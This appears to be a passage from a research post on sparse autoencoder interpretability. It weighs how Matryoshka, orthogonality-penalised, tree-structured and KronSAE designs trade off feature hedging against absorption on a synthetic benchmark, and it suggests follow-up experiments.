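Matryoshka's lead on F1 could thus come partly from F1 not measuring hedging, Matryoshka's main weakness. Its lead on MCC is stronger evidence in its favor, because hedging lowers MCC and is likely in an SAE with a quarter as many latents as features. In this data, nesting seems to have removed more error than it added.

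The data may suit nesting unusually well, though. The benchmark has 128 trees, whose roots are its most common features, and the Matryoshka SAEs had a first block of 128 latents, exactly one for each root. Nobody could match block sizes to a real language model this way, so repeating the test with first blocks of 50 or 300 latents would be useful. The Matryoshka SAEs also trained with a term that revives dead latents, and this term improved their scores most at a low L0.

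Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision, as it does for first letters. Less absorption would contribute to the higher recall, but so would latents that fire more readily in general. Comparing how often each parent's latent fires with and without each child present would easily separate the two here. The drop in firing when the child is present would measure absorption directly, without a probe or ablation.

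### Which remedies have faced these tests

The language-model measurements of hedging cover SAEs with an L1 penalty and BatchTopK SAEs. SynthSAEBench's published results add JumpReLU, Matryoshka and MP-SAE. Neither set includes OrtSAE, C²R, masked regularisation, a tree-structured SAE or KronSAE. Shen and colleagues did test tree designs in a toy setting with known features, but they didn't check for hedging.

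The formulas suggest that an orthogonality penalty wouldn't correct a latent that carries part of a feature with no latent of its own, because the penalty only compares latents with each other. Even if two latents each have a component of 0.24 along the same missing feature, their cosine is only about 0.05. That is below the average of 0.11 between nearest neighbours in OrtSAE, so the penalty would usually have little effect. It could do more about mixing caused by a low L0, where the missing feature often does have a latent, whose cosine with the mixed latent would be about 0.23. The same reasoning applies to C²R, which also compares decoder directions.

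An orthogonality penalty also makes c_dec less useful as a warning. Overlap between decoder directions is a sign of a wrong L0, and the penalty directly reduces that overlap. An SAE trained with the penalty could therefore have a low c_dec even when its L0 is far too small.

Tree SAE probably hedges about as much as a Matryoshka SAE, since its first layer must also reconstruct the input alone. H-SAE gives the reconstruction from its top level alone a weight of just 0.1, below the 0.25 that balanced hedging and absorption in the toy world with three children, and that level can be thousands of latents wide. The low weight and the width should both limit hedging, but they should also weaken protection against absorption. KronSAE is harder to predict because its latents share encoder directions but not decoder directions, and no one has established which matters more for hedging.

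These checks wouldn't require new methods. Measuring hedging degree requires only a finished SAE, 64 extra latents and more training, and an SAE for SynthSAEBench takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on one graphics card.
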